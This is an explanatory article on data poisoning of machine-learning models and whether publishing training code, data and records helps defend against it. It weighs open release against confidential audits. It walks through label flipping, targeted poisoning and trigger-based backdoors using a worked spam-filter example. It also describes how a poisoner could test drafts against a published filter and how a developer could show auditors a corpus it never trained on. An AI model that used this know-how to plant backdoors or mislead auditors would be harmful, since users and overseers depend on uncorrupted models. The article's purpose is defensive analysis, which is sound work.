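# Publishing source code and training pipelines as a defence against data poisoning

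## Data poisoning, and what a developer can publish about a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning system learns from. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour without touching the finished program. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

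One proposed defence against data poisoning is for developers to publish a model's training code, its data and the records of the training run. Outsiders can then look for the corruption, but attackers can read the same material. How much either side gains depends on what the developer publishes and who planted the poison.

### A spam filter, clean and poisoned

Suppose a mail provider trains a small spam filter on 1,000 messages that users marked as spam and 1,000 that they marked as legitimate. The filter gives each word a weight, which is the share of spam messages containing the word divided by the share of legitimate messages containing it. "Invoice" occurs in 20 spam messages (2%) and 200 legitimate ones (20%), so its weight is 0.1. To judge a new message, the filter multiplies the weights of the words in it and marks the message as spam if the product is above 1.

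Now an attacker with a few hundred accounts reports 400 genuine invoices as spam. "Invoice" then occurs in 420 of 1,400 spam messages, or 30%, and its ratio rises from 0.1 to 1.5, which makes the word evidence of spam. NIST calls this label flipping. Poisoning can also work without false labels. In an early attack that NIST describes, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam filled with long runs of words from legitimate mail. Training on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, made the filter count those words as evidence of spam.

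If the attacker repeats the trick for enough common words, the filter blocks so much real mail that users switch it off. This is availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. It tends to be easy to notice because it lowers ordinary accuracy measurements.

Targeted poisoning leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged. If the attacker reports as spam only messages that name one supplier, the filter starts to block that supplier's mail while everything else arrives as before. An accuracy test on a thousand random messages would probably miss the change.

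A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Starting again from the clean 2,000 messages, the attacker sends 50 scams that all contain the made-up order number QX-4471 and marks them as legitimate. No other mail contains that string. If the filter adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the string's ratio is about 0.02, which pushes any message containing it almost fifty-fold towards "legitimate". Two such strings together push it more than two-thousand-fold. The filter treats mail without these strings nearly the same as before. BadNets, the first backdoor attack of this kind on image classifiers, worked the same way. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

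*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares these goals using two sets of inputs, those on which the attacker wants the model to fail and those on which the attacker wants it to keep working. In availability poisoning, the second set is empty. In targeted poisoning, the first set contains only a handful of inputs. A backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working on the whole natural distribution *D* and fail on Pert(*D*), where Pert is the function that adds the trigger. A tester who draws inputs from *D* and does not know Pert will therefore see a model that works normally.

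Surveys differ on how to classify backdoors. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a special case of targeted poisoning, whereas *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) treats them as a separate category because the attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input that carries the trigger. The second description is more useful to an auditor because it explains why a backdoor can stay inactive through any amount of normal use.

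### Where poison can enter the pipeline

The training pipeline is the code and settings that collect, filter and order the data and train the model. A large language model, which learns to continue text, goes through the same stages as the spam filter at a much larger scale. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a Swiss model that is a good counterpart to the toy spam filter.

**Collection.** The mail provider gathers messages and users' labels. The Apertus team gathered text in over 1,000 languages and trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Anyone who can write to a source the developer collects from can try to add poison at this stage.

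Filtering code then discards duplicates, junk and personal information. Poisoned data reaches training only if it passes the filter or someone weakens the filter. A filter can also do harm just by removing data. If it deletes 190 of the 200 legitimate invoices from a spam classifier's training data, the word "invoice" appears in only 10 of the remaining 810 legitimate messages, about 1.2%, compared with 2% of spam, so the classifier treats the word as a sign of spam. An auditor could read every remaining message without finding a false one.

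**Ordering.** Neural networks learn from data in small batches, and the order of the batches affects the result. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can poison a model by manipulating which data the code selects or the order in which it loads them. The spam filter only counts words, so the order of its training data cannot harm it.

During training, code computes the model's weights. Tampering with that code, or with the software it depends on, is called code poisoning, and it can leave the data files untouched. Language models are trained in several stages. Apertus 1.5 starts from the earlier Apertus weights and learns from a further 4 trillion tokens in its smaller version (8 billion weights) and 2 trillion in its larger one (70 billion). It then goes through fine-tuning on example responses, reinforcement learning on problems with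 checkable answers, and training on preferences between responses. Each stage uses its own data, which an attacker could poison. Some of that data comes from other models. According to Zingg and colleagues, Apertus's alignment stage uses responses written by models and partly scored by a language model, and a model that learns from another can inherit its traits.

At release, the developer publishes a file of weights. Somebody with access can edit that file after training, even if the code and data were clean. An outsider can also alter a copy and distribute it under the original name. Users can detect the altered copy by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change when any part of a file changes, but not everyone does.

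### Three attackers

An outside poisoner can only place content where the developer may collect it, such as in a forum post, a web page, a code repository or a batch of reported emails. Zingg and colleagues stress that such an attacker controls very little. The poison makes up a small fraction of the data, and the attacker does not know whether or when anyone will collect it. The attacker also cannot control the filtering code, the order of the data or the weights.

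A malicious insider works for an otherwise honest developer and has privileged access to part of the process, such as the fine-tuning data, the data-loading code or the finished weights. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned data so that the model writes code with more security holes. The insider has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests.

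A dishonest developer plants the fault itself and wants the model to pass audits. It controls the data, the pipeline and the weights. For an audit, it differs from other attackers because it also controls what is published, so it can train on one dataset and release another. An outside poisoner cannot do this, and an insider usually cannot either, so the files an honest developer releases at least reflect what it believes it did.

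### What there is to publish

A developer can release four kinds of thing, in almost any combination.

The *training code* includes the settings and the code for collecting, filtering and loading the data and training the model. The *weights* let anyone run the model and examine its internals. The spam filter's weights are a readable table of words and ratios, and a reviewer who sorted it would notice QX-4471 near one end. A language model has billions of weights, which can't be read as a table of this kind.

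*Training data* can be published as files or only as a list of web addresses from which others must download the content. Developers choose lists for legal reasons and to save storage. Zingg and colleagues note that a list is a weaker disclosure because the content at an address can change or disappear. An auditor who downloads the pages a year later may get content the model wasn't trained on, and a poisoner can destroy the evidence by cleaning up a page. Many releases are also partial. Nvidia, for example, withholds some of the data behind Nemotron 3 because it lacks the right to redistribute it.

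*Records* show what happened in a particular run, and include logs, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the order in which the model saw the data. Developers disagree about which records to include in an open release. Pythia, a set of research models from 2023, comes with its data in training order and with closely spaced checkpoints, as *Puro-2B* (2026) notes in its comparison of open projects. On 30 November 2026 Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training.

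*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a graph in which computations turn some artifacts (a corpus, a set of examples, a set of weights) into others. It calls a model fully open only if every artifact and computation upstream of it is public. A model fine-tuned from another company's weights fails this test if the original data and recipe are missing, however well documented the fine-tuning is. The tracing has to stop somewhere, and the paper stops at widely used public datasets, without following the text back to the people who wrote it. That is a sensible place to stop for reproducing a model, but an awkward one for defending against poisoning, because an outside poisoner tampers with text before it enters those datasets.

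The table below sorts current models by what their developers release. It extends a classification that Zingg and colleagues drew up in October 2026 with several other cases. The information on Meta's Muse models comes from TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which also covers Mistral's latest release. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes LightningLM. Its makers publish the weights and training code but keep the saved training logs in-house, and users must supply their own data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from every major stage, along with code, configurations and data mixtures. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn developed OPEN-1B and describe it in *OPEN-1B* (2026).

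| Level | What the developer publishes | Examples, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access to the model only | OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse Wonder |
| Open-weight | Weights | DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Weights and data | Weights and training data, without the full pipeline | Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
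| Weights and code | Weights and pipeline, without the data | ALIA (Spain), LightningLM 0.1V |
| Fully open | Weights, pipeline, all or most of the data, usually some records | Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5, Marin, Instella-MoE, Nemotron 3 (part of the data withheld) |
| Fully open, with verifiable records | All of the above, plus the means to replay any training step and compare the result exactly | OPEN-1B |

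Zingg and colleagues found no notable model whose developer publishes the data or the pipeline but withholds the weights. There are small research examples, such as *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which reports 48 training runs with public recipes and results but no public weights.

The gap between the open-weight and fully open rows is wide. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to training code or enough information to reconstruct the data, while all 14 releases in the more open group gave both. The average scores were 5.2 and 16.1. Part of this gap comes from how Islam and Zaman formed the groups, since they sorted releases by the availability of code and data. No release in either group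 met all 24 criteria. The word "open" in an announcement is a poor guide to what the developer has published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### The question

People who say that publishing the source protects a model against poisoning may mean any of three disclosures, which differ in how well they protect the spam filter.

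A reviewer who had only the source code could find the line that deletes legitimate invoices, but not the 50 mislabelled scams, because those examples are not in the code.

With the code and data, a reviewer could also find the scams, if they had a reason to look for an odd order number among 2,050 messages. But the provider might have published only the 2,000 clean messages and trained on all 2,050. For this filter, anyone could quickly expose that lie by counting the words again, because counting gives the same answer on every machine. A large neural network is harder to check. Retraining it is expensive, and different hardware rounds sums differently, so even an honest rerun ends with slightly different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove that the provider lied.

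Verifiable records are meant to close that gap. Donaghy and colleagues publish the full pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps of OPEN-1B, and they rebuilt the arithmetic so that an outsider can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. If enough auditors replay enough steps, they establish that these data and this code produced these weights. Replaying steps does not show that the data are clean, so the 50 scams could remain in a verified dataset until somebody notices them.

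Whether publication helps defend against data poisoning depends on what the developer releases and who the poisoner is. For each combination, an evaluation has to estimate how much the release improves an outside auditor's chance of finding the poison and how much easier it makes the poisoner's work. An experiment in which auditors receive the true training set can measure the first effect for an honest developer with a poisoned corpus, but not for a developer who hands over a different set.

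## The case for publishing code, data and training records

The case for openness comes from computer security, and its oldest part is a rule for designing military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key, a short setting that users can change at will, has to stay secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as a maxim that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

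Enemies capture equipment and bribe staff, so a secret that many people share will probably leak. Replacing a cipher method across an army takes much longer than replacing a key, which takes minutes. Designers should therefore rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

A training corpus is a poor secret to rely on, because many employees handle it and a developer can't replace a leaked corpus without training the model again. A defence against poisoning that works only while outsiders don't know which websites the developer collects from could fail when an engineer who knows them moves to another company.

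Kerckhoffs's principle does not by itself require developers to publish. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, points out that designers need only assume the method is public while they create it. A developer could build data filters that work even against a poisoner who understands them, and still keep them private. The argument for publication also depends on the claim that outside reviewers find faults the designers missed.

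Programmers call this claim Linus's Law, which Eric Raymond worded as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Arithmetic shows why it is plausible. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a probability *p* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, a single reviewer will almost certainly miss the fault, but a hundred reviewers have an 87% chance of catching it. This result depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If all hundred run the same scanning program, the chance stays near 2%. If the fault lies outside the material they received, *p* is zero and adding reviewers doesn't help.

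### Carrying the argument over to AI

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding the design of a system that already has the best available defences may make it harder to attack, because the attacker must first work out how it operates.

Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy because designers who count on it can feel safer than they are, and because it tends to weaken the design over time. Attackers can still find a flaw that nobody has published, and other designers don't learn to avoid the same mistake. Hall and colleagues contrast this with NIST's competitions for new encryption standards, in which entrants must publish complete descriptions and anyone may try to break the designs over several rounds. Companies then use the tested methods even inside products whose wider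 design they keep secret.

Hall and colleagues see three parallels with AI. One is the threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks are out of scope. They find that AI researchers have put less effort into defining what their guarantees leave out. With a useful threat model for poisoning, users could see whether a developer had defended only against strangers posting on the web or also against its own engineers.

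Another parallel is outside scrutiny. Software companies once threatened people who reported security flaws, and many now pay them. AI researchers still face some of the old obstacles. Some terms of service forbid the necessary testing, and some developers have told researchers to redact findings. Hall and colleagues want a clear process for reporting flaws. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish after allowing time for a fix.

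The last parallel concerns trust. Few people can evaluate an encryption standard, but everyone who banks online benefits because specialists have done so. Hall and colleagues think AI needs similar arrangements, especially where people cannot opt out of decisions a model helps to make.

The main case study is anonymisation. Companies and governments used to release personal data with the names removed, assuming that nobody could identify the people in it. Researchers then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released. Critics had warned of the danger earlier, but it took working attacks to persuade organisations to change their practice. This is good evidence for open scrutiny, but also a warning to anyone about to publish a corpus, because AOL and Netflix could not take the data back.

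Hall and colleagues also admit that AI differs from security, most of all in the role of training data. A reviewer can usually examine a login program without seeing anyone's password, because the design and the private data are separate. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, so a reviewer can't analyse the model from its code alone. But publishing the data can expose a developer to legal and ethical trouble. Hall and colleagues call this an open problem. It matters for poisoning because the training data, which an auditor most needs, is often the hardest part of the pipeline to release.

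Reporting a flaw is also harder, because it may affect the data's owners and the people the data describes as well as the developer. Publishing the measure a system uses to judge something also makes that measure easier to game, and the authors know of no good counterpart to this problem in security. A data filter is one such measure, so a poisoner who has a copy can revise a text until the filter accepts it.

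The paper supports a more moderate position than "publish everything". Its authors stress that their principles do not require disclosing every detail, and someone who wanted to show a pipeline only to selected auditors could accept most of their argument. They also say that their subject is transparency in general, not securing AI systems, and they do not test whether open data helps anyone find a backdoor.

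### CISA on backdoors

*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, published in 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), makes a version of the argument that directly addresses backdoors. The news site The Stack attributes it to Jack Cable, a technical adviser, and Aeva Black, who headed the agency's open source security section.

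Cable and Black separate harms that a model's operator intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms the operator wants to avoid, such as a vulnerability in a model that helps run critical infrastructure. They expect the second kind to be easier to protect against because the operator wants the protection to work. They suggest that a developer could train "in a publicly verifiable way, or on publicly available data", so that others can study the model and gain confidence that it has no vulnerabilities or backdoors.

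Publishing the data helps protect against an outsider who poisons it, and making training verifiable helps protect against a dishonest developer. An auditor worried about both kinds of attacker therefore needs both disclosures.

Cable and Black of CISA conclude that when a developer publishes weights and training code but withholds the data, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". They infer that such a developer has its own responsibility to ensure the model's outputs are safe. "Limited" seems accurate, since users can still test a model without seeing its data. Cable and Black base their view on experience with open source software and cite no experiment on poisoned models.

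### The dispute over the definition of open source AI

When Cable and Black wrote, people did not agree on what "open source AI" meant. Later that year, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open source software, released version 1.0 of an AI definition. It requires the weights and the complete source code for training and running the system. As BigDATAwire (2024) reported, it does not require the training data. Developers must instead give enough information about the data, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

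The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes by legal status. The last column of the table below adds what each class would give an auditor looking for poisoned data.

| Class of data | What the developer must provide | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | The data | The training examples |
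| Public: anyone may inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it | Whatever is at the address on the day of the download |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to obtain it | The examples, if the auditor can pay and the supplier's copy is unchanged |
| Unshareable: health records, for example | A detailed description | No examples |

Suppose privacy law stops the mail provider from sharing its spam filter's training messages. The provider could still meet the definition by describing how it collected the 2,050 messages and how users labelled them. Even an honest and complete description would not mention the 50 scams containing QX-4471, because the provider doesn't know they are there.

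Critics raised this problem before the release. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a thread on the Initiative's own forum, attacked the first release candidate. It opens with a security professional's argument that, without the training datasets, nobody can detect and prevent all backdoors or check where the data came from. Users of a model from Meta or Mistral can at least rely on the company's reputation and the model's many other users. Users of a model from an unknown developer have neither, and the critic concludes that they accept a risk that is "impossible to mitigate". The critic compares this to old freeware, which people could run for free but whose source code they could not read.

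Another participant imagined a model that adds an advertisement to every answer. In free software, a user could delete the code responsible and recompile, but a user who had only the model's weights would depend on the developer's goodwill. This overstates the difference, because users can often change a model's behaviour by training it further. But they have to notice the behaviour first, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

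The critics' argument is strong on backdoors and on the origin of data, and weaker elsewhere. The opening post blames missing data for eleven kinds of vulnerability. These include attacks that exhaust a system's computing resources, but an operator can limit those without reading the corpus. "Impossible to mitigate" also goes too far. Without the data, a company loses one way of finding the fault, but it can still restrict what a model has access to, or keep a person in charge of its important actions.

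Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that a neural network's training data is its source code, so the Open Source Initiative's definition makes no sense because it permits secret data. He granted that medical and other private data pose a difficulty and proposed calling systems trained on such data "open weights" instead. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, replied under the post that developers must release all the data they can legally share. The Initiative's published answers support him, but the text of the definition asks only for descriptions of the data and lists of where to obtain it. An auditor may therefore receive only descriptions and lists, even when the developer could legally share the data.

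The Open Source Initiative's main reason for not requiring developers to release all their training data is legal. Laws that let a developer train on data often forbid passing it on. For example, the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining permit training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it, according to an article at All Things Open. The Initiative also wants open source AI to exist in medicine, and expects that requiring all data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Developers also have an incentive to keep their sources secret. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* points out that proving what a closed company trained on is hard and expensive, so developers who name their sources take on a burden that secretive competitors avoid.

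The Initiative also rejects the comparison between data and source code. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged that modifying a system depends more on the training and data-processing code than on the data. They may be right, and the definition is designed to protect the freedom to modify, but an auditor is looking for poisoning. Somebody can adapt the spam filter without its original messages and carry QX-4471 into the new version.

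The Open Source Initiative acknowledges the security objection and responds by pointing to the drawbacks of the alternative, but it does not show that a description of the data protects users as well as the data itself would. It suggests that users could retrain a model on only the public part of its data. This would remove any poison in the private part, but it would require a new training run and produce a different model.

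As a compromise, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes requiring the datasets but accepting openly accessible data even if its licence falls short of open source standards. That would work well for auditors, who need access to the text to find poison but don't need the right to republish it.

EleutherAI, the laboratory behind Pythia, endorsed the definition even though Pythia's training data is public. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, said in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* that the definition served independent researchers and would promote transparency among the largest developers. Both are reasons to value openness, whether or not it stops poisoning.

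### What the case has to show

Publication can defend against poisoning only if the poison is visible in what the developer releases. Poisoned data, tampered code and edited weights each require a different disclosure before there is any chance of detecting them.

Hall and colleagues cite an earlier warning from Schneier that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix what they find. This is harder for language models because their training data is so large. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus model. Reviewers must therefore search with software, and many teams may all miss the same poison if they use the same software.

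The case for publishing depends on defenders gaining more from it than attackers do. Cable and Black report a consensus in the security field that publishing tools with both defensive and offensive uses helps defenders more, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway. That reason is weaker for a private training pipeline, because an outside poisoner may be unable to study it unless it is published.

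The case for openness is clearly stronger in one respect for backdoors than for accidental software flaws. Attackers and defenders both have to search published code to find an accidental flaw, but a poisoner already knows the trigger, so keeping the data secret hides the backdoor from everyone except the person who planted it. Publication may still let other attackers find and use the trigger before anyone repairs the model, and it may help a poisoner prepare to attack the next model. A developer that trains each new version on the same sources with the same filters has to weigh that later risk against the benefit of what reviewers find in the current release.

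## The case for showing the pipeline only to chosen auditors

Publishing a training pipeline helps reviewers look for poisoned data, but it can also show attackers how to plant it. A developer can try to avoid this by withholding the pipeline from the public and letting a few outside auditors examine it in confidence.

### How a poisoner could use a published pipeline

Suppose the mail provider publishes the code that collects and cleans the training messages for its spam filter, and an outside poisoner reads it.

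The collection code lists the data sources, so the poisoner can see that the provider accepts reports from free accounts, and open some. For a language model, the code would list the websites the developer collects from, so an attacker would know where to plant a page.

A poisoner who has the cleaning code can find out in advance which messages it will accept. Suppose the poisoner needs 50 scam messages to reach training, and the code accepts one draft in twenty. Without the code, the poisoner has to submit about 1,000 messages and hope nobody notices so many. A poisoner who has a copy can test drafts privately and submit only 50 that pass.

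An attacker can also see from the code which checks are missing. If no step looks for odd strings that appear only in legitimate mail, a trigger like QX-4471 should get through. An attacker without the code could guess that this check is missing, but after a wrong guess they may have to wait months for the developer to train another model.

Almost all of this helps only the outside poisoner. A malicious insider already knows the pipeline or can look up most of it, although someone who works on fine-tuning data might learn from published code how colleagues screen the pretraining data. A dishonest developer wrote the pipeline, so publishing it teaches them nothing. Withholding it suits them, because only the chosen auditors can then inspect it from outside.

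Even an outside poisoner may not need the code. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems, including one on Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed Tay racist and offensive language through a "repeat after me" function, and it then used that language with other people. The users only had to know that Tay learned from what they typed. Similarly, anyone can guess that developers of large language models collect text from popular websites.

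The details of a data filter are harder to guess than the list of data sources. They are also easier to replace than a corpus, since a developer can move a cutoff or add a check before the next training run. That makes them a little like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and more reasonable to keep secret than the list of sources.

Zingg and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that open data and open pipelines can both raise an attacker's chance of success, though open weights help attackers most.

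### Who recommends withholding

Two widely used security guides advise developers to limit what they publish. As of July 2026, MITRE's catalogue recommends limiting the release of data, algorithms, model architectures and checkpoints that a company uses in its products, or similar ones. It also suggests considering carefully whether to publish researchers' names and department structures, because an attacker might infer the technology from them.

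Many of the reasons given for showing the pipeline only to chosen auditors concern reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a target before choosing a method. Several others concern stand-in models. An attacker who knows the data and design can train a similar model, practise on it in private, and then attack the real one. In one MITRE case study, researchers reverse-engineered the feature extractor in a Kaspersky antimalware product, which is the code that turns a file into the measurements the model judges. They trained a stand-in on files labelled with the product's own verdicts, then altered malware until the stand-in missed it. Most of the altered files also got past the real product. This was an attack on a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning, but it shows that knowing how a system processes its data can help an attacker. It also shows the limits of secrecy,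 because the researchers recovered the extractor from software installed on users' machines.

MITRE explains the poisoning risk in only one sentence, noting that published datasets can be a target for poisoning attacks. This is a real risk for anyone who later trains on a tampered copy, but it's a weak reason to tell a developer to keep its own corpus private.

The other guide is the AI Exchange run by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Its *1. General controls* recommends minimising access to technical details that could help attackers choose and tailor an attack, and considering this risk before publishing technical articles. It also says there is some advantage in using technology that attackers know less well, but warns that developers must weigh this advice against a separate recommendation to be transparent.

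OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* covers protection inside the company. It tells developers to secure training data, test data, weights, source code, configuration and technical documentation, using measures such as encryption and staff screening. The reasons differ from item to item:

- If source code or configuration leaks, the only harm listed is to intellectual property.
- If training data leaks, the harm is to confidentiality, since the data may contain personal information or company secrets.
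- If the model leaks, a competitor may profit, and an attacker can also experiment on the copy to find inputs that work against the original.

Poisoning falls under a different heading, integrity, which means protection against unauthorised changes. A poisoner inside the company's systems needs to edit the data, not just read it. OWASP therefore recommends restricting who has access, logging suspicious changes (for example, those made outside office hours) and storing hashes of the data to detect tampering. Limits on editing, change logs and hashes work just as well when the public can download a copy of the corpus. They also offer some protection against insiders, which hiding the corpus from the public does not. The guidance supports locking the pipeline against changes more strongly than it supports hiding it.

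Developers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but Zingg and colleagues find no simple and reliable way to patch a language model, so a flaw that reviewers make public may stay open to attack for longer. They don't recommend a particular level of openness, but suggest that a middle option, such as publishing the weights and pipeline but not the data, might suit some uses. That option would help a developer worried about copyright, but it would show outside poisoners the filter, which is the part whose secrecy probably helps most against them.

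### Trade secrets, privacy and copyright

Security is only one reason for keeping a pipeline private. Hall and colleagues list several others that sceptics of transparency have given, including innovation, trade secrets and data privacy. These may be good reasons for secrecy even if it does nothing to stop poisoners.

Protecting trade secrets is the most obvious reason to limit who sees the pipeline. OWASP describes source code, configuration and parameters as typically critical intellectual property, and a competitor who read a developer's filtering code could copy years of work. A confidential audit protects against this fairly well, as long as the auditors keep what they see secret and don't later work for a rival.

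Privacy is a reason to limit even the auditors' access. If a corpus contains medical records or private messages, each additional reader intrudes further on the people described, whatever the terms of the contract.

Copyright gives developers two reasons to withhold training data. A developer may be allowed to train on a text but not to redistribute it, as with the withheld part of Nemotron 3's data. Zingg and colleagues note that proprietary data can improve a model and that its owners are unlikely to agree to publication. A developer may also be unsure whether it was allowed to use a text at all, and publication would let anyone search the corpus for their own work. According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data.

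These reasons make a stronger case for confidential auditing than the attacker's advantage does. Many developers won't publish their data whatever the effect on security, so without a confidential audit, the data would often get no outside review.

### What auditors need to see

Some developers would prefer auditors to see less than the full pipeline. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

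Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call that claim unsubstantiated and argue for much deeper access. The table below lists the levels of access they distinguish. The last column applies their distinctions to poisoning.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to queries | Testing triggers the auditor can guess |
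| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | A better-guided search for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it | Looking for signs of a backdoor inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, settings, training data, the developer's own test results | Looking for the poisoned examples and the tampered code |

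An auditor needs more than the weights. In the spam filter example, black-box tests would probably miss QX-4471. The weights would reveal it, but only the training data would lead the auditor to the accounts behind the 50 scams, and perhaps to other poison from the same accounts. In Casper and colleagues' classification, even unrestricted access to a model doesn't include the data or the source code.

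Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw if they have the fine-tuning data and the model's weights from before and after the attempt. Documentation of the tests the developer has already run also lets auditors spend their time on different ones.

Casper and colleagues review existing research and mention data poisoning only briefly, as one of the risks that access to training data helps to investigate. Their best examples of data audits are studies by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. Poisoned examples may be harder to recognise than such content because they can look harmless even when someone inspects them. Experiments that give the training data to some auditors but not others test the value of access more directly.

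*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit and that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Black-box tests also examine the actual system rather than documents about it, which matters because a dishonest developer could give auditors a clean corpus that it never trained on. But Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place. An audit for backdoors therefore needs both black-box tests and deeper access.

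As of January 2024, developers were offering much less than this. Casper and colleagues found that companies mostly evaluated their own proprietary models and chose which results to publish. As far as the public knew, the outside auditors companies invited could only query the model and read limited documentation, such as a model card (a short summary of a model and its intended uses).

### The terms of a confidential audit

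Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without letting them walk away with the model.

With remote access, auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive the results, but cannot copy the weights. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and dataset, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real ones. This would suit searches that auditors can specify in advance, such as counting rare strings that occur only with one label. It would suit open-ended browsing less well, which auditors may need because they may not know what poison looks like until they find it. Deciding which results are safe to release is also difficult, because an auditor could reconstruct weights from some combinations of internal values. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

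With on-site access, auditors work in a secure room at the developer's premises and have unrestricted access to the model. This is more flexible than remote access, but more expensive. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries.

Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, train in handling sensitive information and work under terms that specify what they may disclose about each client. AI auditors could do the same.

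Auditors checking for poisoning should see the material that the filters rejected as well as the final corpus, because a filter can do harm by deleting the wrong material. They also need the data from every stage of training, including any that the developer bought or generated with another model.

### Objections to confidential auditing

A developer that chooses and pays its auditors can choose lenient ones, or drop an auditor who finds too much. Casper and colleagues accept that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. They point to US financial auditing, where a board sets common standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has rules on auditors' independence. Companies there still hire their own auditors, so the rules reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. A regulator could go further and assign the auditors. Without some such rule, a confidential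 audit offers little protection against a dishonest developer, who has the most to gain from choosing lenient auditors.

Confidential audits also involve fewer reviewers. To match the hundred independent reviewers in the earlier example of Linus's Law, five auditors would each need about a 33% chance of finding the fault, instead of 2%. That may be achievable for full-time specialists who can consult the developer's engineers and examine data that the public would never see. But the public may include someone with an unusual idea about where to look, and a contract can't guarantee that an auditor will have one. Birhane and Thiel, for example, searched public datasets without needing a developer to appoint them.

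The public also can't check what the auditors report. "We found no backdoors" could mean that the model is clean, or that the auditors ran one scanner over a tenth of the data. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, which would at least let readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The developer could also publish hashes of the files the auditors examined, so a second team could confirm it had received the same files. If the auditors do find poison, they could publish the details once the developer has replaced the model, much as security researchers do with software flaws. Users would still have to trust that the auditors are competent and that the developer trained the model on the files it showed the auditors.

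Finally, a pipeline kept secret can still leak. In one exercise in MITRE's catalogue, a team entered a network with a valid account, copied a model and its training data, and used them to prepare inputs that fooled the live system. Casper and colleagues reply that legal duties could make auditors about as safe as the developer's own employees, who may even be the greater risk because competitors try to recruit them. But auditors add to the number of people with access, so the total risk still rises. A leak wouldn't undo the auditors' earlier findings, but it could leave an honest developer worse off than publication would have, because a poisoner who steals the pipeline has no reason to share it with people who might spot its weaknesses.

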